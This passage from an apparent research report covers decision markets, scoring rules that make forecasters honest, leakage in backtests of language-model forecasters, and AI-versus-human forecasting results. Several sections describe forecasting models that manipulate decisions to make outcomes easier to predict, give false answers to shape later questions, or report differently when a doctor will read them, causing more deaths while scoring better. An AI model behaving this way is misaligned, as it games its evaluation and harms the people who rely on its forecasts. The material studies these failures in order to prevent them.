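Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every action some chance and to pay more for forecasts about unlikely actions. Let φₐ be the probability that the decision maker takes action a after reading the final forecasts, and let s(pₐ, o) be a strictly proper score for the forecast pₐ when the outcome is o. If the decision maker takes a, the forecaster receives s(pₐ, o)/φₐ. Her expected reward is

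Σₐ φₐ × E[s(pₐ, o)]/φₐ = Σₐ E[s(pₐ, o)].

The probabilities cancel, so she expects the same reward as if the decision maker had taken every action once and scored every forecast. A false forecast can still change which action is likely, but she no longer gains from that change. The false forecast also lowers her expected score for the action she misrepresents.

Acting at random without the division is not enough. The table shows the forecaster's expected reward in Othman and Sandholm's example, first when the decision maker always takes the favoured action and then when the other action has a 1% chance.

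| Forecasts for the better and worse actions | Favoured action always taken | 1% chance of the other action, score not divided | 1% chance of the other action, score divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5 and 0.25 | −0.693 | −0.692 | −1.255 |
| False: 0.2 and 0.25 | −0.562 | −0.566 | −1.479 |

Without the division, she would still earn more by lying, because the false forecast counts against her only one time in a hundred. The division gives that one occasion a weight of 100, which makes honesty more profitable than lying.

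Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant rarely marks unless those questions count for more. They will ignore any question they know the assistant never marks, however much it is worth.

For the same reason, a market cannot guarantee honest forecasts about an action that has no chance of being taken. Two forecasters who disagree only about that action would expect the same reward from any given forecast, so no payment rule can make each strictly prefer to report their own belief. Bail records likewise cannot show how defendants whom no judge releases would have behaved if released.

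Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that forecasters only need to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. Forecasters do not need to know the probabilities in advance, so the decision maker can read the final forecasts and then give the most promising action a probability close to 1.

### The price of rare actions

A weight of 100 makes rewards very uneven. Suppose the manager hires B with probability 0.99 and A with probability 0.01, and pays $1,000 for each unit by which a forecaster reduces the Brier loss. A forecaster raises the estimated chance that A would finish on time from 60% to 70%. If the manager hires A, she gains $7,000 if the project finishes on time and loses $13,000 if it finishes late. There is a 99% chance that the manager hires B and she neither gains nor loses anything. If her 70% estimate is right, her expected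 gain is $10. The theorem assumes that forecasters care only about expected reward, but many people would refuse to risk $13,000 for an average gain of $10.

Wang and Pfeiffer's version limits what forecasters can lose by having them buy securities. Suppose the manager hires A with a probability of 1%, and a security on A's success pays $100 if A is hired and the project finishes on time. A trader who thinks that A has a 70% chance of finishing on time expects to receive $0.70 on average, so she would buy at $0.60. She cannot lose more than that price, but she expects to lose all of it 99.3% of the time. The decision maker still has to be able to pay the large sums, and Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero.

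An evaluator learns slowly about rare actions, just as it learns slowly from rare erasures. Giving the few observed outcomes more weight does not add information. Taking an action 4% of the time instead of 1% would roughly halve the standard error, but a company would do something it thinks unwise four times as often.

The harm from acting at random depends on how bad the action is. A 1% chance of hiring A lowers the probability of finishing on time from 80% to 79.9%. In the intensive care example, withholding extra care from 1% of patients would cause about seven more deaths per 1,000 patients. Hudson argues that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. If forecasters expect the hospital to ignore the draw whenever it selects ordinary care, they again have no incentive to be honest about ordinary care.

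In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), Wang and Pfeiffer simulated decision markets with software agents that each held part of the relevant information. The agents learned from rewards scaled in this way. But simulated agents can repeat a decision as often as the researchers like, and a bad random choice harms nobody, so the simulations leave out much of what would make the design difficult for a hospital to use.

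### Actions drawn by lot and actions chosen on purpose

A forecast can be right about actions chosen at random and wrong about the same actions when people choose them. Suppose half of a company's new products succeed 80% of the time and the other half succeed 20% of the time. The company uses a private test to tell them apart and launches only the better ones. A forecaster who has not seen the test result should give a product an 80% chance of success if the company chooses to launch it, but 50% if the company launches it at random.

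Both forecasts are correct, but they answer different questions. If the board takes 80% to be the effect of launching and stops using the test, half of its launches will fail. A court can make the same mistake with the failure rate among released defendants. Conversely, forecasts scored only on launches drawn by lot are 30 percentage points too low for the launches that the company chooses. This is a case-mix gap, because the company chooses only good products.

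Adding a few random launches barely changes the conditional forecast. If a coin toss settles 2% of the company's decisions and the market scores all launches equally, 98% of the scored launches are still deliberate, and the best forecast is 79.4%. Dividing each launch's score by the probability of that launch removes the bias only if the market uses the right probability for each product. With the coin tosses, the company launches a good product with probability 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.01, so each bad launch should count 99 times as much as each good one. The best forecast is then 50%. If the market instead divides every score by 0.5, the overall share of products launched, the best forecast stays at 79.4%.

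Outsiders cannot calculate the right probabilities without seeing the test result, and Hudson notes that decision makers may not know their own exact probabilities either. Chen and colleagues' design avoids this problem because the decision maker sets the probabilities from the published forecasts alone, then draws the action at random with those probabilities. Even the favoured action is chosen this way, with a probability of perhaps 0.99, and its forecast describes the conditions in which the company will use it. However, the company must either reveal its private test result to the forecasters or ignore it.

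Public information that arrives late can also give the two questions different answers. Suppose developer A has an 80% chance of finishing on time, while developer B is equally likely to have a 90% chance or a 30% chance. Just before the market closes, a reference will reveal which is true of B, and the manager will then hire whoever looks better. B gets the job only if the reference is good, and otherwise the market cancels all bets on B. The best early forecast for B is therefore 90%, although hiring B immediately would give only a 60% chance. A manager who acted on the early forecasts would choose B over A and lower the chance of finishing on time by 20 percentage points.

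Once everyone has read the reference, an honest forecast for B shows what would happen if the manager hired B. Random choice with the right weights also corrects the early forecast. B then has a small chance of getting the job even after a bad reference, and the large weight on that case lowers the best early forecast to 60%. Without random choice, a conditional forecast shows the effect of an action only if the decision can't depend on information about the outcome that forecasters don't yet have.

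### Influence that remains after the draw

Randomising the action does not stop people from reacting to the forecasts in other ways. Suppose the market gives developer A a 70% chance of finishing on time. The manager reads this, hires A when the draw selects A, and adds weekly reviews that raise the chance to 85%. The manager has read the forecast in every case that the market scores, so more draws would not show how A would have done if the manager had not read it.

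The market scores its forecasts on outcomes that include people's reactions, unlike the counterfactual oracle design, so it measures accuracy in use for the actions drawn. Forecasters who expect the reviews have a reason to move their forecasts towards 85%, although a forecast that high might persuade the manager that reviews are unnecessary. They may also gain by choosing a forecast for its effect on the outcome, as a predictor can when it makes a single prediction that people react to. The company would also have to hide some forecasts at random to measure the effect of publishing them.

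A predictor can also influence the outcome when an action is described vaguely. Hudson imagines a diner who asks a predictor how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant. If the forecasts do not specify a dish, the predictor can steer the diner towards a cheap one by predicting that they will not enjoy the meal. Describing actions in more detail reduces this influence but makes the list of options much longer. Hudson proves that, with the scoring method described below, the diner can find the best option by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other, so 1,000 options would take about ten comparisons.

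Forecasters may also care about the decision for reasons unrelated to their score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. Her choice does not affect the rain, so she can score the forecast whatever she decides. But the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the risk of rain. Boutilier proposes payments that offset what the forecaster loses by being honest. The mayor can calculate them exactly only if she knows how much the booking is worth to the forecaster.

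### Avoiding the lottery

A company that wants only a good decision can ask an expert for a recommendation and offer a share of the profit. In Chen and colleagues' main example, a company is choosing between solar and wind power, and an expert thinks solar has a one in three chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. If either would make $3 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, a 1% share would be worth $10,000 on average for solar and $12,000 for wind. The expert therefore recommends wind, and the company can always follow the advice.

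This method works for only one expert and does not produce reliable forecasts for the rejected option. It also requires the company to specify what it wants. That may be easy for a company interested only in profit, but Hudson points out that it is often difficult, and researchers face the same difficulty when they try to give an AI system the right goals.

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) propose scoring forecasts against something the decision cannot affect. Suppose a company has run a small private survey about a new product. Experts forecast the survey result without seeing it, and the company scores them on that result whether or not it launches the product.

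In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the private signal is positive with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An expert who thinks that the product has a chance x of success should therefore forecast a positive signal with probability

(2/3)x + (1/3)(1 − x) = 1/3 + x/3.

The company can convert this forecast back into a chance of success and always take the action that looks best. In the simulations, the agents learned to perform about as well as a statistical model that had all of their information. But the conversion turns an error of one percentage point in the signal forecast into an error of three points in the chance of success. It also depends on knowing how closely the signal follows success. If a survey is less informative than the company believes, the converted forecasts will be wrong even if experts forecast the survey's results perfectly.

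### Scoring forecasters against each other

In Hudson's own method, at least two forecasters predict the outcome of every action, and each receives their own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, these final scores always sum to zero. The decision maker takes the most favourable forecast for each action and chooses the action for which that forecast is best. The method needs neither random choices nor a list of which outcomes are good.

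In Othman and Sandholm's example, two honest forecasters each receive zero. If both instead give the better action only a 0.2 chance, the decision maker takes the worse action. Both were honest about that action, so each again receives zero, and neither benefits from its being easier to predict. Either could do better by honestly forecasting 0.5 for the better action, which would lead the decision maker to take it and would beat the rival's 0.2 by an expected 0.223. A forecaster who exaggerates the worse action's chance to 0.6 gets it chosen but loses an expected 0.253 to an honest rival.

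Hudson proves that it is always an equilibrium for everyone to forecast honestly, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that treats outcomes alike and achieves this must be zero-sum in the same way, and concludes that developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

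The theorem guarantees honest forecasts for the action taken but not for the others. In the example, both forecasters could give the worse action any chance from about 0.08 to just under 0.5, and neither would have a reason to change. If they went below about 0.08, one of them could gain by overstating the action's chance enough to get it chosen, because that forecast would still be more accurate than the rival's. Hudson suggests occasionally choosing at random to get honest forecasts for more actions. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' design, the decision maker can exclude any catastrophic action from the random choice.

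The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one knows more than the other, the incentive to mislead can return. Suppose developer A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance, but a less informed rival gives A only 50%. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the manager hires B and both forecasters receive zero. If she says 81% for A, the manager hires A. Her forecast is off by 11 points and the rival's by 20, so under the Brier loss she gains an expected 0.028 by getting the worse developer hired.

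The theorem also assumes that each forecaster cares only about their own score. Two forecasters who both want the worse action for some other reason could agree to understate the better one. Their scores always add up to zero, so the agreement would not lower their combined score. Hudson considers unequal knowledge less of a concern when the same AI model makes both forecasts, but such forecasters might also be more likely to share a goal other than their score.

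Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Hudson compared ordinary scoring with two zero-sum versions. In one, a model competed against an identical copy of its own forecasts, and in the other, it competed against a slightly different forecast of its own.

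With ordinary scoring, the model became the most accurate on the actions the decision maker took, because it steered the decision towards outcomes that were easy to predict. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. An evaluator who saw only the actions taken would have picked this model as the best. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

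Hudson then retrained models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Competition between two slightly different forecasts reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. Competition between identical forecasts did about as well as removing the reward, as expected, because the two methods train the model in almost the same way. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule or averaged the forecasts before making the decision. In all these experiments, the true probabilities depended only on the situation and the action, so the forecasts could influence which action the decision maker took but not how well that action worked.

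## Language-model forecasters tested on questions already resolved

Decision markets can't score forecasts until the outcome is known. Researchers who test language models as forecasters often avoid this wait by backtesting, which means asking about past events as if from an earlier date. The model cannot influence these events, but it may have been exposed to their outcomes. Such a leak creates a behaviour gap, because the model can recall outcomes in the test but has to predict them for the questions people bring to it in use.

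### Questions that give away their answers

A model can sometimes deduce an outcome it hasn't read about from the fact that the question has already been resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if an evaluator in 2025 includes the question in a set of resolved ones, the answer must be no. A model can work this out without knowing anything about the Queen's health, as long as it realises that the test is taking place in 2025.

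The answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set, and at least 10% in another, followed from the date in this way. If a model can deduce the answers to a tenth of the questions with certainty and its Brier loss on the rest is 0.20, its average loss falls to 0.18. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test. That rule removes many questions with distant deadlines, so the test covers fewer long-range forecasts.

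Some researchers generate questions from news reports after the event. One such question asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think of asking this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions in that data set are similarly over-specific, though they call this judgement subjective. They also trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from the set, without giving it any news. On later four-choice questions it picked the right answer up to 80% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. It could not have known about the events, so it must have relied on patterns in how the questions were written. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing gives 50%, the same method reached only 55% and 59%.

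### Search results and training cutoffs

Most language-model forecasters search the web before they answer, and in a backtest the evaluator limits the search to pages from before the simulated forecast date. These limits are unreliable. A search for the Japanese peace group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to January to September 2024, returned a page dated January that mentioned the group's Nobel Prize, which the committee announced in October.

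Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because today's search engine ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "Yamal" with results limited to the first half of 2022, the top five included a Barcelona fan forum discussing Lamine Yamal, then an obscure 14-year-old footballer. A model that sees this result could infer that he later became famous. An evaluator could use an older or simpler search method, but the model would then probably find less useful evidence than in live use.

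The model's training data can also reveal outcomes. Developers publish a cutoff date for these data, and evaluators often assume that the data contain nothing about later events. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this might have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Using only events after the model's release is much safer, but few questions resolve before a newer model replaces it.

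### Estimating what a leak is worth

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the leak with a causal diagram. Events after the pretend date settle the question and also generate news reports, some of which enter the model's training data. A path therefore runs from the events through the reports to the forecast, even if the test question never appears in the training data. A model trained only on text from before the pretend date would have no such path.

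Evaluators commonly look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. But a model's training data is also more up to date for events close to the cutoff, so its scores can fall on later questions even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier loss relative to a crowd forecast, so the usual check would have flagged them for leakage.

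Zhang and Stadie prove that evaluators cannot work out how much leakage lowered a model's loss just by testing it on more questions. If a model's measured loss on possibly leaked questions is 0.15, its loss without the leak could be anything from 0.15 to 1. Evaluators need some outside reference to narrow that range.

They also model how much a leak helps on a single question. Let b₀ be the Brier loss of the forecast the model would have made honestly, and suppose that leaked knowledge moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times as large, so the loss falls by

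b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀w(2 − w).

If a model would forecast 0.4 without a leak and the event happens, its loss b₀ is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.7, cuts the loss to 0.09. This partial leak therefore gives three-quarters of the benefit of a complete one. Leaks matter most for surprising outcomes, because a model that would have forecast 0.9 anyway can reduce its loss by only 0.01.

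Zhang and Stadie estimate the leak in two ways. First, they look for a sudden jump at the cutoff, assuming that legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. Second, they compare the tested model with one that has not seen the outcomes. If the tested model's advantage over the crowd shrinks by 0.05 between the earlier and later questions, and the comparison model's shrinks by 0.03, they attribute the remaining 0.02 to the leak. This works only if both models' legitimate knowledge fades in the same way. When they deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the comparison, the estimated leak for one model rose to 0.055, although a better-matched comparison had found no significant leak.

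Their data are 1,646 resolved yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, each with a crowd forecast made before the outcome. To check the methods against a known leak, they trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that one copy's text included documents giving the outcomes of some questions and the other's had those outcomes removed. One document per question that gave the outcome lowered the loss by about 0.01, and 64 lowered it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the reduction ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

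The jump at the cutoff was a correct sign of the planted leak, but at 0.052 it was more than twice the true average benefit of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model also learned to lean towards "no", which made its forecasts on later questions worse and enlarged the jump.

Zhang and Stadie found one clear signal among current models. GPT-5.5's advantage over forecasts that related models had made in real time was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). The estimate uses only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff, and a comparison with models from other companies gave a difference of 0.034, which was not statistically significant. The difference concerns questions near the cutoff, so it cannot be added to GPT-5.5's average loss as a correction.

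They found no significant leak in the other models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. But the tests could reliably detect only leaks that improved a model's score by roughly 0.05 to 0.11, and forecasting rankings depend on much smaller differences. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, beat market prices by 0.017 on ForecastBench. An undetected leak could therefore give a model a larger advantage than superforecasters' skill gives them over the market.

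### The questions in a live test

A live test avoids leakage by collecting forecasts before anybody knows the outcomes. But the organisers still have to choose questions that resolve soon and have answers everyone can check. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, for example, one question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates the rest from databases. In the version that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflict and followed two templates, for example asking whether a country would have more of some type of event in a given month than its recent average. Other templates asked whether a French weather station would be warmer on one date than another. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions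 resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare with language models.

The mix of questions can determine which forecaster scores better. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others has an average loss of 0.125. A second forecaster, who knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers the loss on the others to 0.15, has a better average of about 0.10. An insurer that only asks about rare disasters should still choose the first forecaster.

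Questions from the same period can also depend on a single event. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and every question in a test has a 2/3 chance of "yes" if one party wins and a 1/3 chance if the other does. A forecaster who honestly says 0.5 each time has an expected loss of 0.25. One who bets on the first party by always saying 2/3 has an expected loss of 0.22 if that party wins and 0.33 if it loses. The gambler is worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. When many systems enter, the winner in any one period may have guessed right about an event that affected many questions. Paleka and colleagues do not claim that current models gamble this way, but they recommend testing over several periods.

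### Live results against human forecasters

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds of entrants forecast such things as the price of Brent crude and whether a US state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months.

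Rankings in the cup also depend on how many questions people answer. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a standard Metaculus bot came 33rd against 1,130 humans in the spring cup, which puts it in the top 3%. Against only those who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, it came 33rd out of 54.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between its professional forecasters, called Pros, and the best bots. It hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots cannot copy them. In the table, a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

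| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten Pros' small summer lead could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The results do not prove that the teams are equally good. In the spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

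Results from ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

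### The same systems on different questions

AI systems caught up with superforecasters first on ForecastBench's database questions. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in preliminary results. On market questions, only two did, one from the company Cassi AI and one anonymous. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that language models have an advantage on database questions because they can quickly look up data and calculate past frequencies, while market questions often require judgement about events with no close precedent.

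Entrants see the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, which gives them a large hint on the market questions. ForecastBench tests its own baseline models with and without this price. Dominus compares the results on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
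| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models do little better than answering 50% every time when they aren't shown the price, and when they are shown it, they do worse than if they had copied it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus analysed, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they were shown, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price.

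When a client wants a forecast about something no market covers, a score earned with access to market prices may be far too optimistic. The best systems search for evidence and have other tools that the baseline models lack, so without those prices they would probably lose less than the 16.6 points in the table. How much less is unclear, because nobody has published the same paired test for them.

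In the spring Metaculus tournament, the bot team beat the Pros on numerical questions by 3.47 points but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. There were only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus warns against inferring much from the differences.

Clients also ask types of questions that tournaments rarely include. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement, but a newer benchmark was not ready.

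The institute is also using the strategy game Freeciv to test forecasts of what an action would cause. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to observe what would have happened under every option. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions might be similar in both.

Long-range forecasts are even harder to check. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Its answer was 7%, with a note that the country does not routinely count colds, so it may be impossible to tell whether the rate has halved. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes using Metaculus's forecasting tool to estimate the chance that AI will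 kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Good results over four months are weak evidence that such long-range forecasts are accurate.

### Forecasts that people act on

People already pay for AI forecasts and act on them. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government and gives a large American company scenarios for regulation in its industry. Mantic's co-founder, Toby Shevlane, thinks AI forecasts are "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets, because some customers use them to decide on trades. Other AI forecasts are public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts by three start-ups beside those of human experts.

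No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether such forecasts changed a price, a policy or an event. Shevlane's remark is an impression from someone who sells forecasts, and he gave no figures. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, suggests that the harder problem may now be how to use accurate forecasts.

The best evidence from real-world use is trading profit. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi grew by 6% from $100,000 between June and September, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it isn't typical, and readers seldom hear about bots that lost money. Profits on Kalshi show that a forecaster sometimes knew better than the market. But a bet on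 the price of oil doesn't noticeably change that price, so these forecasts mostly have no influence on the outcome.

Trading changes the price available to a trader. If a model forecasts a 60% chance of an event and a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, a small purchase has an expected profit of 10 cents per contract. A large order might push the price to 58 cents and cost 54 cents per contract on average, reducing the expected profit to 6 cents. A backtest that assumes every order goes through at the historical price would overstate the profit on the large order.

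The problem is more serious for forecasts of share prices, because the price is also the outcome. In *The New Quant*, a survey of more than fifty studies of language models in finance, Fu (2025) says that researchers report trading costs and capacity inconsistently. Capacity is the amount of money a strategy can handle before its own trades use up the profit, so it partly measures the strategy's influence on prices. A fund that buys because a model predicts a rise will help cause the rise, and may push the price down again when it sells.

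### How much influence would matter

For most questions in these tournaments, a forecast probably has a negligible influence on the outcome. Tesla's quarterly deliveries depend on factories and millions of potential buyers, few of whom will read a bot's estimate. Those who do will also learn little from it if it is close to a public market price.

A forecast that slightly changes the chance of the event it predicts loses little accuracy, because the Brier loss squares the error. If a forecast is exactly right before anyone reads it, and reading it then moves the chance of the event by one percentage point, the error adds only 0.0001 to the loss, ignoring any change in the question's difficulty. On the same basis, a shift of about 13 points would add 0.017, the margin by which superforecasters beat market prices. Leakage, question selection and access to market prices can all affect scores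 by more than this.

The argument fails when the person who reads the forecast controls the outcome. A start-up's estimate of whether a state will restrict data centres has little effect on the outcome if a hedge fund reads it, but could have a large effect if the governor does. Government and corporate clients often ask about matters they can influence, and they pay for forecasts partly to prevent bad outcomes. A company that learns it has a 70% chance of breaking a new regulation will presumably change its plans, and the forecast will then look too high, as a patient's risk score does when treatment works.

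It also fails when many people act on the same forecast, as with the newspaper that predicts a bank run. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other co-founder, told The Straits Times that AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets. If he is right, people who check market prices will increasingly be reading AI forecasts. Systems built on the same few language models may also make the same mistakes, so their trades would reinforce errors that a more varied group of traders might have corrected.

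Forecasting firms could measure how much their forecasts affect outcomes by withholding some at random, as hospitals can with risk scores, but only if clients agreed and brought enough similar questions. This is more plausible for routine decisions, such as loans, than for a single change in the law.

Benchmarks are unlikely to reveal how forecasts affect outcomes, because their designers tend to leave out the questions where this effect is strongest. For example, Manifold invites users to motivate themselves by creating markets on their own goals and betting that they will succeed, while other people bet against them. A forecast on such a market can affect whether somebody goes to the gym. Paleka and colleagues recommend that benchmarks filter out personal questions of this kind as irrelevant.

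## A predictor trained on the past and then consulted about the future

Developers also train forecasting systems on questions whose outcomes the forecasts cannot influence. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes one method. A language model writes several forecasts, with its reasoning, for each of a set of resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The developers rank the forecasts by how close they came to the outcome, so that 5% ranks above 10% if the event did not happen, and train the model on these rankings. Its forecasts on a separate set of questions then improve.

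In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein ask how a predictor trained on historical data will behave once its predictions affect outcomes. The data contain no example of this, so we cannot tell from them whether the predictor will ignore its influence or exploit it. Hudson and Treutlein call a predictor consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict, and consequence-aware if it takes them into account.

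### Rules that fit the past equally well

A consequence-blind predictor can still learn a great deal about how forecasts influence people, because historical data describe many forecasts by others that changed events. It might predict that a newspaper's AI will publish a forecast and that readers will react, without identifying that AI as itself. Hudson and Treutlein would prefer a predictor whose model of the world does not include itself. They expect this to be hard to build, since a capable system might infer its own existence from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions.

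A predictor can predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, as the counterfactual oracle does, and still not be consequence-blind. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer to impress their friends in the real one.

Training might also give a predictor a goal that extends beyond the current question. If it has learned to minimize its total error over all future questions, it might give a false answer now so that people ask fewer and easier questions later. If it has learned to be right in hindsight, it would use any later opportunity to make an earlier prediction come true. On historical data, either predictor would give the same answers as an honest one, because no answer affects later questions or their outcomes. Hudson and Treutlein think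 training may well produce a predictor that treats each question separately, but they know of no way to verify this.

### Two predictors in intensive care

In the intensive care example from *Joint Scoring Rules*, extra care lowers the patients' risk of death from 90% to 20%. The unit gives extra care only to patients whose predicted risk is above 70%. Suppose that developers train two predictors on records from before the unit used predictions, when all these patients received ordinary care. Predictor A always reports a 90% risk. Predictor B reports 90% when nobody will read the prediction and 70% when a doctor will. B has to tell the two situations apart, but the date of admission may be enough, since no doctor will read a prediction about a patient who left years ago.

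On past patients, both predictors have an expected Brier loss of 0.09. When doctors read the predictions, A's report of 90% prompts extra care, and only 20% of the patients die. A's expected loss is then

(0.9 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.65.

B's report of 70% is not above the threshold, so the patients receive ordinary care and 90% of them die. B's expected loss is

(0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13.

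| Predictor | Report when unread | Loss when unread | Report in use | Loss in use | Deaths per 100 patients in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.65 | 20 |
| B | 90% | 0.09 | 70% | 0.13 | 90 |

Testing the predictors on more past patients would not help an evaluator choose between them, because they give the same answer for every one. Measuring their accuracy in use would distinguish them, but B, the wrong choice, would score better, with a loss one fifth of A's. If a hospital chose B for that reason, 70 more of every 100 patients would die.

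If the doctors read a report above 70%, they give extra care and 20% of patients die. Otherwise, 90% die. No report they could read would therefore be accurate, but B's report of 70% has the lowest expected loss. Any higher report has an expected loss of more than 0.41, and of the reports that leave care unchanged, 70% is the closest to the 90% death rate.

A's extra loss in use is 0.56, all of which is an influence gap. B's extra loss of 0.04 is a behaviour gap. B has no influence gap because its patients receive the same care as they would without a prediction. An evaluator who tested for manipulation by checking whether predictions changed outcomes would therefore suspect A and clear B.

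A randomised trial of the kind hospitals can run on risk scores would rank the predictors correctly, since it would show that A prevents 70 deaths per 100 patients and B prevents none. Hiding some predictions at random after the predictor has answered would also help. Unlike a test on historical records, it would force B to give the same report whether or not a doctor was going to read it. If B reported 70%, its loss on the hidden predictions would be 0.13, compared with 0.09 for A, and if it reported 90%, it would save as many patients as A.

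### Why a proper scoring rule can reward influence

B's behaviour is an extreme case of a general incentive. Let R(p) be the probability of an event after people have read a report of p. The expected Brier loss is

(p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)).

If the report has no influence, R(p) is constant and the predictor can reduce only the first term, its error. If the report does have influence, the predictor can also reduce the second term by making the outcome easier to predict. When R changes smoothly, the expected loss changes with the report at the rate

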